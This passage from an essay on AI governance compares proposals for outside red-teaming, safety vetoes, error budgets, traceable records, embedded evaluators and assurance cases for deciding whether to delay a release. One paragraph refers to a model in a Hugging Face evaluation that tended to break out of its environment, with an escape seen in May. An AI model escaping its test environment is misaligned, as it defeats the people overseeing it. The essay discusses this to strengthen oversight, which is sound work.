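| Wallach and colleagues | Varied experts who help define what a test measures | Before anyone writes the test | None |
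| Singh and colleagues | Red-teamers and the public | From early development | Influence on design |
| Majumdar and colleagues | A mixed red team | From first idea to retirement | Advice |
| Gillespie and colleagues | A network of outside scholars | Continuously | None |
| Kroll and colleagues | Critics, and leaders who commit to limits | From design to operation | Depends on rules set beforehand |
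| Barkett and colleagues | Independent safety staff and outside investigators | Before each stage, and after incidents | Safety staff can delay or stop it |

A veto has drawbacks. Safety staff who are blamed for every accident but get no credit for a useful product may become too cautious. Engineers may also hide problems from colleagues who can stop their work. Aviation partly avoids this by separating the investigator, the NTSB, from the regulator, the FAA. Of the two, only the FAA can ground an aircraft. Barkett and colleagues want a similar investigator for AI, independent of both the companies and their regulator. It would do more to prevent a second accident than a first, so it could not replace someone who can stop a release.

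A less absolute arrangement would copy the limits on failure that, as Kroll and colleagues describe, internet companies set for their own services. If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, the allowance for failures in a 30-day month is:

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 ≈ 43 minutes

Once failures have used up the 43 minutes, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable. Leaders can often overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. An AI company could similarly agree to delay a release by a week if two expert testers report the same unexplained problem. The company would set this rule before anyone knew which product it would affect, so the testers would not have to justify the delay all over again the night before a launch.

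Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think that the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

Both papers also recommend better records. Kroll and colleagues distinguish transparency, which can mean publishing almost anything, from traceability, which lets an investigator follow a feature back to the decision and the requirement behind it. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, a traceable record would have linked the change to the assumption about pilots' reactions and to whoever had to recheck it. Traceability makes it harder to hide that an objection was ignored, though it gives nobody the power to stop a release. It can also turn into paperwork, and Kroll and colleagues warn that there is little research on whether the many competing forms for documenting AI systems make anyone safer.

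### Whether embedded evaluators may examine the company

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

It is unclear whether these evaluators are allowed to examine organisational conditions as well as models. Before the Hugging Face attack, tests on the model alone might have shown that it tended to break out of its environment. An evaluator who could also read alert records and talk to staff might have connected the escape that a team saw in May with the alert in June, and asked why the evaluation was still running.

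The contracts would have to give evaluators access to incident reports, staffing plans and the rules for stopping a test. They would also have to let evaluators interview employees and contractors without a manager present, and permit those people to speak despite their secrecy agreements. At least some of the evaluators should know how to study an organisation, since a computer scientist with full access to staff messages may not know what to look for.

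Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who do not depend on a developer for access or money and who can publish their own conclusions. A company that invites evaluators in can usually set their terms, as OpenAI did when it limited METR and Redwood Research to one week in July. Even generous terms would fall short of the recommendation. A voluntary pledge can still do some good, because an evaluator who works in the building every day will hear things that an annual visitor would miss. But a pledge does not by itself give the evaluator a right to delay a release or to stay after an unwelcome finding.

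### Cost, delay and different standards of evidence

Gillespie and colleagues note that red teams are already expensive for smaller companies. Some of these companies may hire specialist firms, which then depend on these clients for further work. A full programme of joint testing with ethnographers, clinicians and members of the public would cost even more, and would make little sense for low-risk software such as a holiday photograph sorter. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with high-risk uses when the eventual users of a general-purpose system are unknown.

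Delay is often the larger expense. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a serious flaw is and how much harm it would do:

delay if chance of a flaw × cost of the harm > cost of the delay

Suppose waiting a week costs a company $5 million and releasing a flawed system would cause $100 million of harm. If a week is enough to find and fix the flaw, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 5%. In the earlier invented example about ChatGPT, testers' unease was justified in about 17% of cases, so the company should wait when testers are uneasy, even though they would usually be wrong.

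Now suppose the company would pay for only $20 million of the harm, because the rest falls on users. Waiting is then worthwhile for the company only above 25%. A manager who did the sum honestly for the company would release a system that ought to wait. Better information alone would not change that decision, which is the strongest reason for giving someone outside the product's management a say.

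One weakness of the calculation is that nobody knows the chance of a new kind of failure very precisely. If a week of testing would find only half of the flaws, the 5% threshold doubles to 10%. A company that waits may also lose customers to one that does not, so each company would lose less under a rule that applies to all of them than by delaying voluntarily.

Computer scientists and social scientists also disagree about what counts as evidence. An engineer may want a repeatable test that produces a number, while an ethnographer may offer a detailed account of four night shifts, which nobody can repeat exactly. A company that accepts only numbers will probably ignore the ethnographer, but one that accepts any plausible story may delay a sound product because of one unusual night.

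Assurance cases, which Kroll and colleagues discuss, can use both kinds of evidence. An assurance case sets out limited claims, the evidence for each, and who has to challenge them. The safety cases that OpenAI now requires for its agents are one example. A hospital with a triage model might claim that patients who need urgent treatment at night receive it in time. An accuracy test, times from patients' charts, and observation of the night shift could each support part of that claim.

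The team should agree in advance on what would disprove the claim. It might decide not to use the model if more than one urgent patient in 100 waits too long, or if an observer sees nurses skip the hourly checks on three nights out of ten. This gives the engineer a threshold and allows the ethnographer's notes to change the result. Both limits depend partly on judgement, so the nurses and patients who would bear the risk should help set them. The hospital also has to name somebody who will keep the model switched off if it fails, and who does not answer to the manager who bought it.
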